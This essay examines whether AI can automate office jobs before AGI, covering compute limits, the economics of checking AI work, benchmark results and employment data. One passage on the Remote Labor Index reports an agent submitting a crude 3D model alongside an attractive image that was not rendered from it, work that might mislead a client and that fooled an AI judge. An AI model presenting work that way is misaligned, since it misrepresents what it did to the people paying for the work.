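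Electricity may run short before chips do. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would probably be possible by 2030, and that power was likely to be the first limit. Runs of that size would be 400 times as large as Grok 4's. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a later Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

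Companies are trying to build on that scale. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but that is spread over several sites, and only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow because bigger data centres and chip factories take longer to build. It gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected date for Meta's Hyperion data centre. By November 2026, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028, so at least some construction is going faster than planned.

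Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current growth can continue until 2030 unless investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly or supplies run short. After that, a slowdown seems likely. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving by 49% a year, a tenfold increase in the computing used for training would take almost six years, compared with about 17 months at the current pace. Better algorithms would still help. But if AGI hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, further progress could depend much more on finding a cheaper way to compute, which would strengthen the case that AGI needs a computing breakthrough.

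## How jobs can be automated without general intelligence

Even if AGI requires a new idea or much cheaper computing, machines could take over a lot of office work before then. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced most switchboard operators during the twentieth century, though they could only connect calls. Connecting calls was nearly all of an operator's job, but most desk jobs mix several kinds of work. A machine that does only some of that work might put people out of work or just change what they do.

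### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. In this *task model*, machines take over tasks, and a job disappears only when the remaining tasks no longer justify paying someone. The US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations lists 18,796 tasks, about 18.5 per occupation (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, 2026).

An administrator at a lettings agency might answer enquiries, draft tenancy agreements, chase late rent and let plumbers in. Software could draft every agreement without threatening her job. If it also took over answering enquiries and chasing rent, the agency would still need someone to let plumbers in, but perhaps only for a few hours a week.

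Few tasks seem ready to be handed over to AI completely. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate how much of each task in the American catalogue the AI agents of October 2026 could do. By these ratings, weighted by employment in 146 countries, people spend 35.2% of their working time on tasks they could at least partly hand over, but only 2.5% on tasks an agent could do from start to finish. In high-income countries, which have more desk work, the first figure is 48.7%.

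The ratings also include barriers to automation. A task may require a body, a legally responsible person, trust built face to face, or access to systems or places an agent can't normally reach. For example, a model can speed up a radiologist's report, but a licensed radiologist still has to read the images and sign. Matching a bank statement to a company's accounts has none of these barriers once the agent has access to both.

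Blind human ratings of 300 tasks agreed closely with the models' ratings, but both were based on written descriptions, and nobody watched an agent attempt the work. The 2.5% figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the gap between helping with a task and finishing it is probably real.

### When a task is worth automating

A firm saves money by giving a task to AI if

$$C_{\text{AI}} + C_{\text{check}} + p\,L < W$$

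where $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the cost of running the AI, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the cost of checking its work, $p$ is the chance that it fails, $L$ is the average cost of a failure, and $W$ is what the firm pays a person to do the task.

Suppose a person does a task for $40. The AI costs $2, checking its work takes $7 of somebody's time, and the AI fails 20% of the time. The total cost of using the AI depends on how much a failure costs.

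| | AI | Checking | Expected cost of failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker catches every failure and a person redoes the task | $2 | $7 | 20% of $40 = $8 | $17 |
| Each failure costs $300 | $2 | $7 | 20% of $300 = $60 | $69 |

In the first case, the firm saves $23 per task. In the second, where failures are discovered only after they have done damage, it would lose $29 per task by using the AI. The AI is the same in both cases, so its success rate alone can't show whether a job is at risk. At these prices, using the AI saves money if a failure costs less than $155. If a failure costs $300, the AI has to fail less than about 10% of the time to save money.

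Better checking would also help. If the checker caught 90% of the failures before they did any damage, the total in the second case would fall from $69 to about $22. The $40 per task for a person also leaves out the cost of human mistakes. A person who made a $300 mistake on one task in twenty would cost $55 per task.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a similar formula for a worker who redoes the errors she catches. So do Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work from 44 occupations. In a sample of 220 tasks, an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review somebody else's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, and reviewers preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. If a person redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time is

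$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360\ \text{minutes}$$

Working alone, GPT-5 was therefore 90 times as fast as an expert, but only 1.12 times as fast once somebody had checked its work and redone it where necessary. With GPT-4o, an older model that won only 12.5% of the time, the process took longer than doing the task by hand. By this formula, a model saves no time until its work is good enough about 28% of the time. AI could therefore improve a great deal without affecting a job, and then start to save time with the next small improvement.

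Assuming that every losing attempt must be redone is too pessimistic, since work can be usable without being better than an expert's. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if failures took no time to fix, GPT-5 would make the work 3.56 times as fast. The real speedup is probably between these two estimates. When other experts rated the losing attempts, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If only that share of losing attempts needed redoing, the work would go roughly twice as fast. Newer models would do better, but even a perfect one that answered instantly couldn't make this process more than 3.7 times as fast, because reviewing takes 27% as long as doing the task.

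Firms could stop checking AI drafts once few enough contain errors. In one of Lijo's examples, finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it leads to ten hours of work. Checking is then no longer worthwhile if fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is that low, a firm would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. An insurer could do that in a week for a common type of claim, but it would take 29 years for a report that a firm writes once a month.

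AI can do some of the checking too. Lijo had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs in which he had planted errors. When it looked up all nine figures, it caught every error. But when he told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong, though 30% actually were, it often didn't look anything up, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment was small, and the model could check the figures against official company filings, while much office work has no similar source to check against.

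*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking work is especially expensive where mistakes take a long time to show. A programmer learns within milliseconds that a program won't compile, but the flaws in a badly drafted will may not show until its owner has died.

The cost rule also leaves out setup costs. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 adapting an AI to the $40 task and saves $23 each time. It has to do the task about 8,700 times to break even, which takes nearly nine years at 1,000 tasks a year. A supplier serving a hundred such firms could recover the same cost in about a month.

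Li and colleagues estimate that if each firm builds its own computer vision system, only about 11% of tasks that involve recognising things by sight, measured by pay, are worth automating. The share rises sharply if one supplier can serve the whole economy. They also find that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost far more than reaching good accuracy, so the cheapest choice is often to let AI do part of a task and pay a person for the rest. They think this arrangement could last, rather than being a brief stage before full automation.

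### Reliability over several steps

An assignment with many steps gives AI more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one failure ruins the result, the chance of getting through ten steps is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If an AI has a 95% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, it has a 0.6% chance of completing a hundred steps in a row. To complete ten steps 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.5% on each. An AI could therefore be good at every task in a job but still too unreliable to do the whole job.

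This calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake until the end. If the AI caught and fixed four out of five of its mistakes, its failure rate per step would fall from 5% to 1%, and it would complete ten steps about 90% of the time. A firm can also have a person check the work halfway through.

Mertens and colleagues found that task length reduced AI's success on written work much less than the simple formula predicts. Tasks that took people ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, starting from an average of 60%. If those tasks had ten times as many steps, the formula would predict a fall from 60% to 0.6%. But each task asked for a piece of text, and the AI didn't have to wait for a client to reply or log in to another company's system. Success falls much more steeply with length in METR's software tests, so it isn't clear which result better describes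 a week of ordinary office work.

### The work that remains

Suppose a solicitors' firm spends ten hours on each house sale, and AI takes over six of them. Each lawyer can now handle

$$\frac{1}{1-0.6} = 2.5$$

times as many sales. The remaining four hours are the bottleneck, and making the AI faster won't help with them. If checking the AI's work takes an hour, five hours remain and each lawyer can handle only twice as many.

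Not counting the time spent on checking, the firm would need the same number of lawyers only if it handled 2.5 times as many sales. It probably won't, because people don't move house more than twice as often when the legal work gets cheaper. With the same number of sales, a firm with ten lawyers would need four. A firm with one lawyer would still need one, who might work shorter hours or take on other work.

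Demand could grow much more for services that many people want but can't afford, such as legal advice for tenants, but the price has to fall first. If wages make up the whole price and customers get all the savings, the price falls by 60%, and customers who keep spending the same amount will buy 2.5 times as much. If wages make up only half the price, it falls by 30%, and customers would have to spend 75% more in total to buy that much and keep everyone employed.

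Cash machines reduced the number of tellers each American bank branch needed, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. For some decades the total number of tellers didn't fall. It fell later, when online banking gave people less reason to visit a branch.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar work within years. But in May 2026 he used the Jevons paradox to discuss what happens "if you automate 90% of the job" (Fortune, 2026). William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Similarly, people could end up doing much more of the 10% that AI doesn't automate. This can happen, but output would have to rise tenfold to keep everyone employed, and it's hard to think of many desk jobs whose customers want ten times as much.

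Li and colleagues describe research by David Autor and Neil Thompson which found that wages rise and employment falls when automation removes the less skilled parts of a job, and that the opposite happens when it removes the expert parts. For example, if software takes over an accountant's data entry, fewer people are qualified for the remaining work, and they can charge more for it. If it takes over the difficult tax questions instead, more people can do the job and the pay falls.

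### Whether enough data could automate desk work

The third claim of the common view has some support inside the AI industry. In 2025, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that today's methods could automate office work even if research stalled. Douglas called current algorithms "sufficient to automate white collar work" if companies had enough of the right data. Bricken expected this within five years, even if people had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Neither expected research to stall. It isn't clear whether they meant nearly all white collar jobs or just a large share.

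Developers could record what people do on their computers, train a model on the recordings, and then use reinforcement learning on results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website works and whether people like it. This could automate a lot of jobs without general intelligence, because the developers would prepare the model separately for each kind of work.

Collecting the data would be expensive, but wages are a much larger expense. Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, or an average of $68 billion per occupation. If employers could save a tenth of that, they could spend almost $7 billion a year on automating each occupation and break even. Douglas and Bricken are probably right that the data would be worth collecting for common jobs, but it might not be for a job that only a few hundred people have. A screen recording also misses whatever happens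 off the screen, such as a manager's reasons for turning a client down.

Patel (2025) disagreed in an essay that June. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for his podcast, on tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the models five out of ten. He still paid people for this work because they learned what he liked and improved, while a model did not retain his preferences after the session ended. He compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. He thought that if progress stopped, AI would do many small tasks but less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

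This disagreement is smaller than it seems. If 20% of white-collar jobs disappeared, both Patel and someone who had predicted that AI would take many desk jobs would have been right. His argument is much stronger against predictions that AI will replace nearly all office workers or that AGI is near. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Douglas and Bricken expected agents to manage taxes by the end of 2026.

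Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a little extra training would probably solve Patel's podcast problems, but that no company had yet made this easy. He thought AI had bigger weaknesses than its inability to learn on the job, such as getting confused during long tasks. But he too doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

AI companies have since tried something close to what Douglas and Bricken proposed. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms that build environments where models practice tasks such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training will be pointless if models soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they don't. His second point fits the common view quite well. Companies that have to teach AI each piece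 of software separately don't have AGI, but they may still be able to automate the jobs they train it for.

An AI might also learn a job without changing its weights. A later essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast sets out the case that continual learning "may simply not be necessary" if models get good enough at using what they have seen within a session. A model that could keep six months of a firm's work in its context might learn the firm's habits as a new employee does. This would weaken Patel's objection, but a session would have to last far longer than the few hours or days most agents work at a time.

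### Slow adoption and specialised services

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts opinions about AI and jobs into three groups. One group, "the alarmed", expects AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour within about a decade. Another, "the patient", expects a more gradual change in which AI displaces some work and helps with the rest.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are probably the best-known advocates of the view that the transition will be slow. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI would spread through the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly even when technology changes fast. One of their examples was a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They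 also expected more and more people to work at supervising AI, so checking its work would become part of somebody's job.

Their 2026 essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (linked in Willison 2026), applies the argument to programming, the desk job where AI has advanced the most. It argues against the idea that job losses follow once AI becomes capable enough. The cost rule supports part of this. A programmer who can generate code almost for free still has to find out what the customer wants and make sure the result is safe to use.

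But if offices take thirty years to reorganise around AI, AGI could arrive before most of the job losses, contrary to the common view. However, AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a new competitor can build its whole business around AI instead of waiting for older firms to change.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2019 that companies might develop advanced AI as many separate services rather than a single general system. Each service would have a limited job, such as translating documents, designing circuits or checking another service's work, and some would help create new services. An office could then automate most of its work by combining services, even though none of them could do everything.

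So far, the leading AI companies have instead each sold a few broad models that can attempt almost anything, and customers specialise them with instructions, tools and access to files. But Drexler's idea still describes how many of these systems work. For example, one copy of a model writes a report while another checks its figures, and neither needs to be able to do the rest of the business's work.

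### Where automating desk work becomes AGI

The more desk jobs AI can do, the harder it is to say that it lacks general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel uses "AGI" to mean AI that outperforms leading professionals at nearly all the desk tasks in every desk occupation, at an acceptable cost. Under this definition, AI could take many desk jobs before AGI arrives, but not all of them, because AI that could replace every accountant, lawyer, programmer and research mathematician would already be AGI.

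LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to beat leading professionals, but an employer might replace an average clerk with AI that is only as good as the clerk. In principle, cheap and mediocre AI could take nearly every desk job without meeting the definition. This seems unlikely for the hardest jobs, though, because a company that might lose a billion-dollar lawsuit has little reason to save money on a worse lawyer.

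AGI could also exist before any desk job disappears completely. LEAP's definition allows AI to fall short on 10% of the tasks in each occupation, or about two tasks in a job with 18. If people had to do those remaining tasks, every occupation could still employ people, though perhaps far fewer.

Drexler's services could together amount to a general intelligence. Suppose there were a separate service for every desk task and another that decided which to use. A customer could ask for any desk work and receive it, without noticing that no single service was generally intelligent. Drexler's title, *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, describes the whole collection as a kind of general intelligence.

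A job that the developers hadn't prepared for would be a good test here too. A collection of services that needed thousands of recordings for each job couldn't do the new one until enough people had been recorded doing it.

AI could do many desk jobs long before it can do all of them. In another of Patel's interviews, AI progress researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu distinguished AI that can do "literally everything" a remote worker does from AI that can do most of it. Patel asked Erdil why the first should take another 30 years. Besiroglu expected it somewhat sooner, but he too thought the timing depended on whether AI had to do "everything". If the last few tasks are that much harder than the rest, AI could take over a large share of desk work decades before anyone builds AGI.

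## What current AI has done to desk work so far

By December 2026, AI could do most short written tasks from office jobs well enough for the results to be usable, but it completed only a small share of whole projects to a professional standard. Its measured effect on employment was also small, and appeared mainly among freelancers and workers in their early twenties.

### Single written tasks

The broadest test of single tasks is the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to select tasks from the American catalogue of occupational tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They tested 6,648 of these, with up to two examples of each. Five of 41 models attempted every example, and an experienced worker scored each answer from 1 to 9 on how a manager would probably judge it.

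A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough for the manager to accept without edits. The table shows the share of answers from all 41 models that reached each standard, and the share Mertens and colleagues project for the best models of 2030.

| Standard, with no editing | All models tested | Best models in 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% | 85–96% |
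| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

The projection extends a short trend in which the best models' success rate rose from about 60% to 70% between mid-2024 and the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues assume that the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by the same amount each year. The log-odds rose from 0.41 to 0.85 over that period, or about 0.35 a year. At that rate, the best models would be near 78% now and 92% at the start of 2030. They call this a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

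The success rate also varied by type of work, from 49.8% in law to 69% in installation and repair, where the models did only the written part of the job. It was 63.9% in office and administrative support.

These results come from unusually tidy tasks. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the model had to answer in no more than 700 words. Someone who answers complaints at an electricity company has to find out what happened to the customer's meter before writing a reply, and the study didn't test that step.

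### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons come from software tasks of very different lengths. METR has skilled people do each task to see how long it takes them, has the AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^k}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the length at which the AI succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and $k$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

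The Mythos preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, $k$ is about 0.84, and the same curve gives the task lengths for higher success rates.

| Success rate | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours |
| 95% | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

The last two rows are calculated from a fitted curve, not measured by METR, and the curve is least reliable near its ends. But they show why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a firm can hand over two days of work without checking it. Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in February 2026, writing that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

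METR considers measured time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its current set of tasks can't properly test horizons that long. The best models now exceed that limit, but nobody knows by how much.

Time horizons may also be a poor guide to desk work outside software. AI's success rate falls about four times as steeply with task length in METR's data as in the MIT study. Mertens and colleagues checked whether very short programming tasks explained the difference, but leaving them out hardly changed the slope. Errors in their workers' time estimates could explain the difference only if the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think a more likely reason is that a program either works or doesn't, while a manager may accept many different versions of a memo.

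In the MIT data, doubling the length of a task lowered AI's success rate by only about two percentage points. When success depends so little on length, a small improvement greatly extends the horizon, which is the length of task AI can do at a given success rate. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend and is equivalent to a gain of eight to ten percentage points a year in success on a fixed task. Mertens and colleagues prefer the yearly figure, and it is more useful to employers, whose tasks stay about the same length.

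### Professional documents and whole projects

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work from 44 occupations, uses longer tasks than most of those in the MIT study. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a quote for a medical equipment customer. Other experts compared an AI's attempt at each task with a professional's, without being told which was which. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched or beat the professional 13.7% of the time, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. In autumn 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues reported 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, and by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

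OpenAI has since developed a second version with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, International Business Times UK reports, so the models were still improving in November.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to test AI agents on whole freelance projects instead. They hired 358 experienced freelancers from Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. After checking these, they had 240 projects, each with the instructions, the input files and the finished work. An AI agent gets the instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

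| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the tasks | Experts wrote them for the test | Mostly projects that freelancers had already done |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Typical result | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, videos, designs, audio |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The February scores are from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026). In the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the data company Scale AI. That is six times the best score when the index launched, but Fable still failed about five projects in six.

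A whole project is harder partly because its pieces have to fit together. One of them asked for a dimensioned floor plan, several furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. An agent could draw a good floor plan and still fail because the pictures showed a different room. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists what went wrong in the projects that earlier agents failed. In 45.6% the work looked amateurish, in 35.7% something was missing or unfinished, in 17.6% there were broken or wrongly formatted files, and in 14.8% parts of the work contradicted each other. (Some projects had more than one problem.)

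For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 made a crude, untextured 3D model, but it also used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't rendered from it. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work. An AI judge that the researchers tested had the same weakness, because it couldn't use the design software well enough to inspect such work. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. This is worrying, at least in design, for the many companies that use AI to check AI's work.

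The price matters too. The researchers allowed Fable up to $150 of computing per project. Suppose a client always tries Fable first, spends the full $150, and hires a freelancer at price $W$ whenever it fails. This saves money only if

$$150 + 0.842\,W < W$$

which means that the project would have to cost more than about $950. The average project in the index cost $633 and half cost $200 or less. Many attempts probably used less than the limit, and prices for AI tend to fall, but the client would also have to spend time checking the results.

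The difference between tasks and projects explains only part of the gap between the two tests. Mazeika and colleagues needed work that judges could inspect in a web browser, so the index contains a lot of video, design and 3D modelling, which AI is worse at than text. They left out customer service, tutoring and other work that involves talking to the client. Projects that took people longer also weren't harder for AI. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours. An accountant therefore can't infer much about her own job from Fable's 15.8%.

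However, tests closer to her work support the same conclusion. APEX-Agents gives AI models assignments from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones. These assignments take experts only about two hours, yet Brand and Burnham put the best score at 30% in February 2026, when the best score on GDPval was 74%. GDPval supplies each model with exactly the files it needs, whereas finding those files is a large part of many desk jobs.

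*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported on 2 November that the best model scored 12% on a newer, even harder test, made up of long assignments in eleven valuable fields, including law, finance and chip design. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster.) In one finance assignment, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts it needs in some 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored 0% in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by 26 November.

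SemiAnalysis chose these assignments to be difficult, so 12% isn't an estimate of how much professional work AI can do. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in fields such as biology. A model that scores zero on a private equity deal may have done most of the reading correctly. But a firm that wanted to replace a junior associate, rather than help one, would need a model that could finish the assignment.

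Even much higher scores wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that in all the tests they reviewed, the model gets one set of instructions and produces one result. In a real job, an employee asks the boss what she meant, shows her a draft and finds out halfway through that the client has changed his mind. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI mastered these tests, office workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do.

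### How much people and firms use AI

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Firms have been slower to adopt it. In July 2026, 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI.

That 22% is the share of firms that said they use AI in any part of the business. Until late 2025, the bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and about one firm in ten said yes. Most of the jump between the old and new figures therefore comes from the change in wording. Under the broader wording, the share rose steadily from 18% to 22% in eight months.

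The 22% is a share of firms, so a plumbing business with four employees counts as much as a bank with 100,000. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so more than 22% of workers probably have an employer that uses it. But a firm can answer yes because one person in marketing writes advertisements with a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how much work is done with AI.

Firms that already use AI seem to be using it much more. OpenAI's business customers sent 3.5 times as many requests per active user to its most advanced models in November 2026 as in April, according to Newsroom America. Technical departments led the increase. Some of these requests probably replaced ones to older models, and an agent can make many requests while doing a single assignment, so useful work must have grown by less.

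Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compared 101 countries and found that people used Anthropic's Claude more in countries with more work that an AI agent could at least partly take over, with a correlation of 0.86. Countries with a lot of such work are mostly rich, though, and people in rich countries adopt most software sooner. The correlation across occupations was lower, at 0.69.

### What happens to the extra output

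Programmers have used AI more intensively than almost any other group of office workers, so their output should show what happens after adoption. A study by He and colleagues looked at a firm whose developers doubled their pull requests, which are batches of changes that programmers submit for others to review and add to the shared code. That is a large effect, but pull requests are only an intermediate step toward the finished product that customers pay for.

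Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further along the process. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but raised the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. If both increases applied to the same developers, there would be

$$\frac{2.8}{1.3} \approx 2.2$$

times as much coding activity behind each release as before.

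Some of the extra activity may have made the software better, which wouldn't show up in a count of releases. Programmers may also split their work into smaller pieces when AI writes it, so the same program involves more activity. But much of the explanation is probably that AI still leaves some work to people, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code. Downloads are limited by how much time people have to try new apps, which doesn't increase when developers write them faster.

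If AI makes a programmer only 30% more productive by the measure that matters to the business, her employer can't replace half the team. Whether the employer will eventually employ fewer people depends on how much more software customers want. The studies measured only output, so they don't show whether employment will fall.

### Freelance work

Job losses should appear among freelancers first, because a client who can get a translation from a chatbot doesn't post the job. An employer must stop hiring or dismiss someone before AI reduces its payroll.

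SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand fell by about 7% in the types of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, work history and ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Perhaps clients think almost anyone can do the job with AI, so they might as well pay less.

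Seven per cent over more than three years is a gradual fall, but other figures look much worse. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article from October, cites the data company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork postings in 2025. Postings for writing fell by 32%, for IT and networking by 27% and for translation by 20%.

Such counts can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects Upwork. Postings fell in 11 of the 12 main categories, and the whole market shrank by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. Some clients may have moved to other websites or had less money to spend. The 29.3% fall in entry-level postings over the same six months is a better clue to AI's effect. If they had fallen only as fast as the market, there would have been about 14% more of them. Upwork's managers also told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.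 Those contracts include a lot of ordinary freelance work, since half the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less.

AI has also created freelance work. According to Huxiu, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, though the average contract paid 13% less. *Work at the Frontier*, a study that OpenAI did with Upwork and published in November, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both findings can be true if AI projects pay better than other projects but less than they used to. OpenAI and Upwork would both like freelancers to have a future with AI. The translators who lost work also aren't necessarily the people who get the new contracts.

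### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence about employees comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who use payroll records covering millions of American workers. In August 2025 they reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement" because they don't find the same pattern in the workforce as a whole.

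A gap of 19% can arise even if fewer than 19% of these workers lost their jobs, because it compares exposed occupations with others that may have grown. Suppose two occupations each employed 100 young people in 2022. If the exposed one now employs 85 and the other 105, the gap is 19%, but only 15 jobs have gone. Most of those 15 jobs may have gone without anyone being dismissed, since a firm can shrink its youngest group just by hiring fewer graduates as existing staff get older.

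AI may affect beginners most. New employees rely mainly on textbook knowledge, which a language model can also supply. Someone with fifteen years at the firm also knows which customers pay late and why the last computer system failed. Firms may also find it easier to give beginners' tasks to AI, because experienced colleagues already check that work.

Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI can mostly be done at home. Beginners learn partly by sitting next to experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home might prefer to hire people who need less training. Young people would then lose ground in these same jobs even without ChatGPT.

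Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in their 2025 paper that the gap remained when they left out occupations that people can do remotely. This weakens the remote-work explanation but doesn't rule it out, because few highly exposed jobs are left, and those may be unusual. The timing is ambiguous too. Remote work spread in 2020, more than two years before the gap opened, but firms were so short of staff in 2021 and 2022 that they hired beginners anyway. Interest rates also rose steeply in 2022, which hurt technology companies and slowed their hiring just before ChatGPT appeared.

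The gap's growth from 13% to 19% is some evidence that AI is contributing to it. The changes in interest rates and the move to remote work were no longer new by 2026, while AI had improved a great deal. Still, the gap could grow for a while without any new cause, because each year of weak hiring adds another small group of recruits.

The result also depends on which jobs count as exposed. The Stanford economists measured exposure by share of tasks in their 2025 paper. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the share of working time spent on exposed tasks. For massage therapists, exposed tasks such as keeping records and writing treatment plans make up 44% of all tasks but only 16% of working time. Weighting by time replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations and shifted the top of the list from clerical towards analytical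 work. Nobody seems to have repeated the Stanford comparison with these weights. If AI is the cause, the gap should be at least as large when researchers sort jobs by time.

Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, or about ten million in half a year, so AI's share would be about 1%. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, since blaming AI sounds better to investors than blaming falling sales. Others may cut jobs because of AI without mentioning it. The figure also can't include people a company never hired.

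So far, AI has probably left some young people without a first desk job and has certainly reduced some freelancers' income. The third claim of the common view, that current methods will automate many desk jobs, implies a much larger effect. But most of these employment figures are from before autumn 2026, and agents that can work on a folder of files for hours had been on sale for only a short time then.

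### Two earlier forecasts of job losses

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, which they defined as a probability above 70%. They trained a statistical model on 70 occupations that machine-learning experts had judged, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. The model used nine features of each job, such as how much persuasion, originality and manual dexterity it requires.

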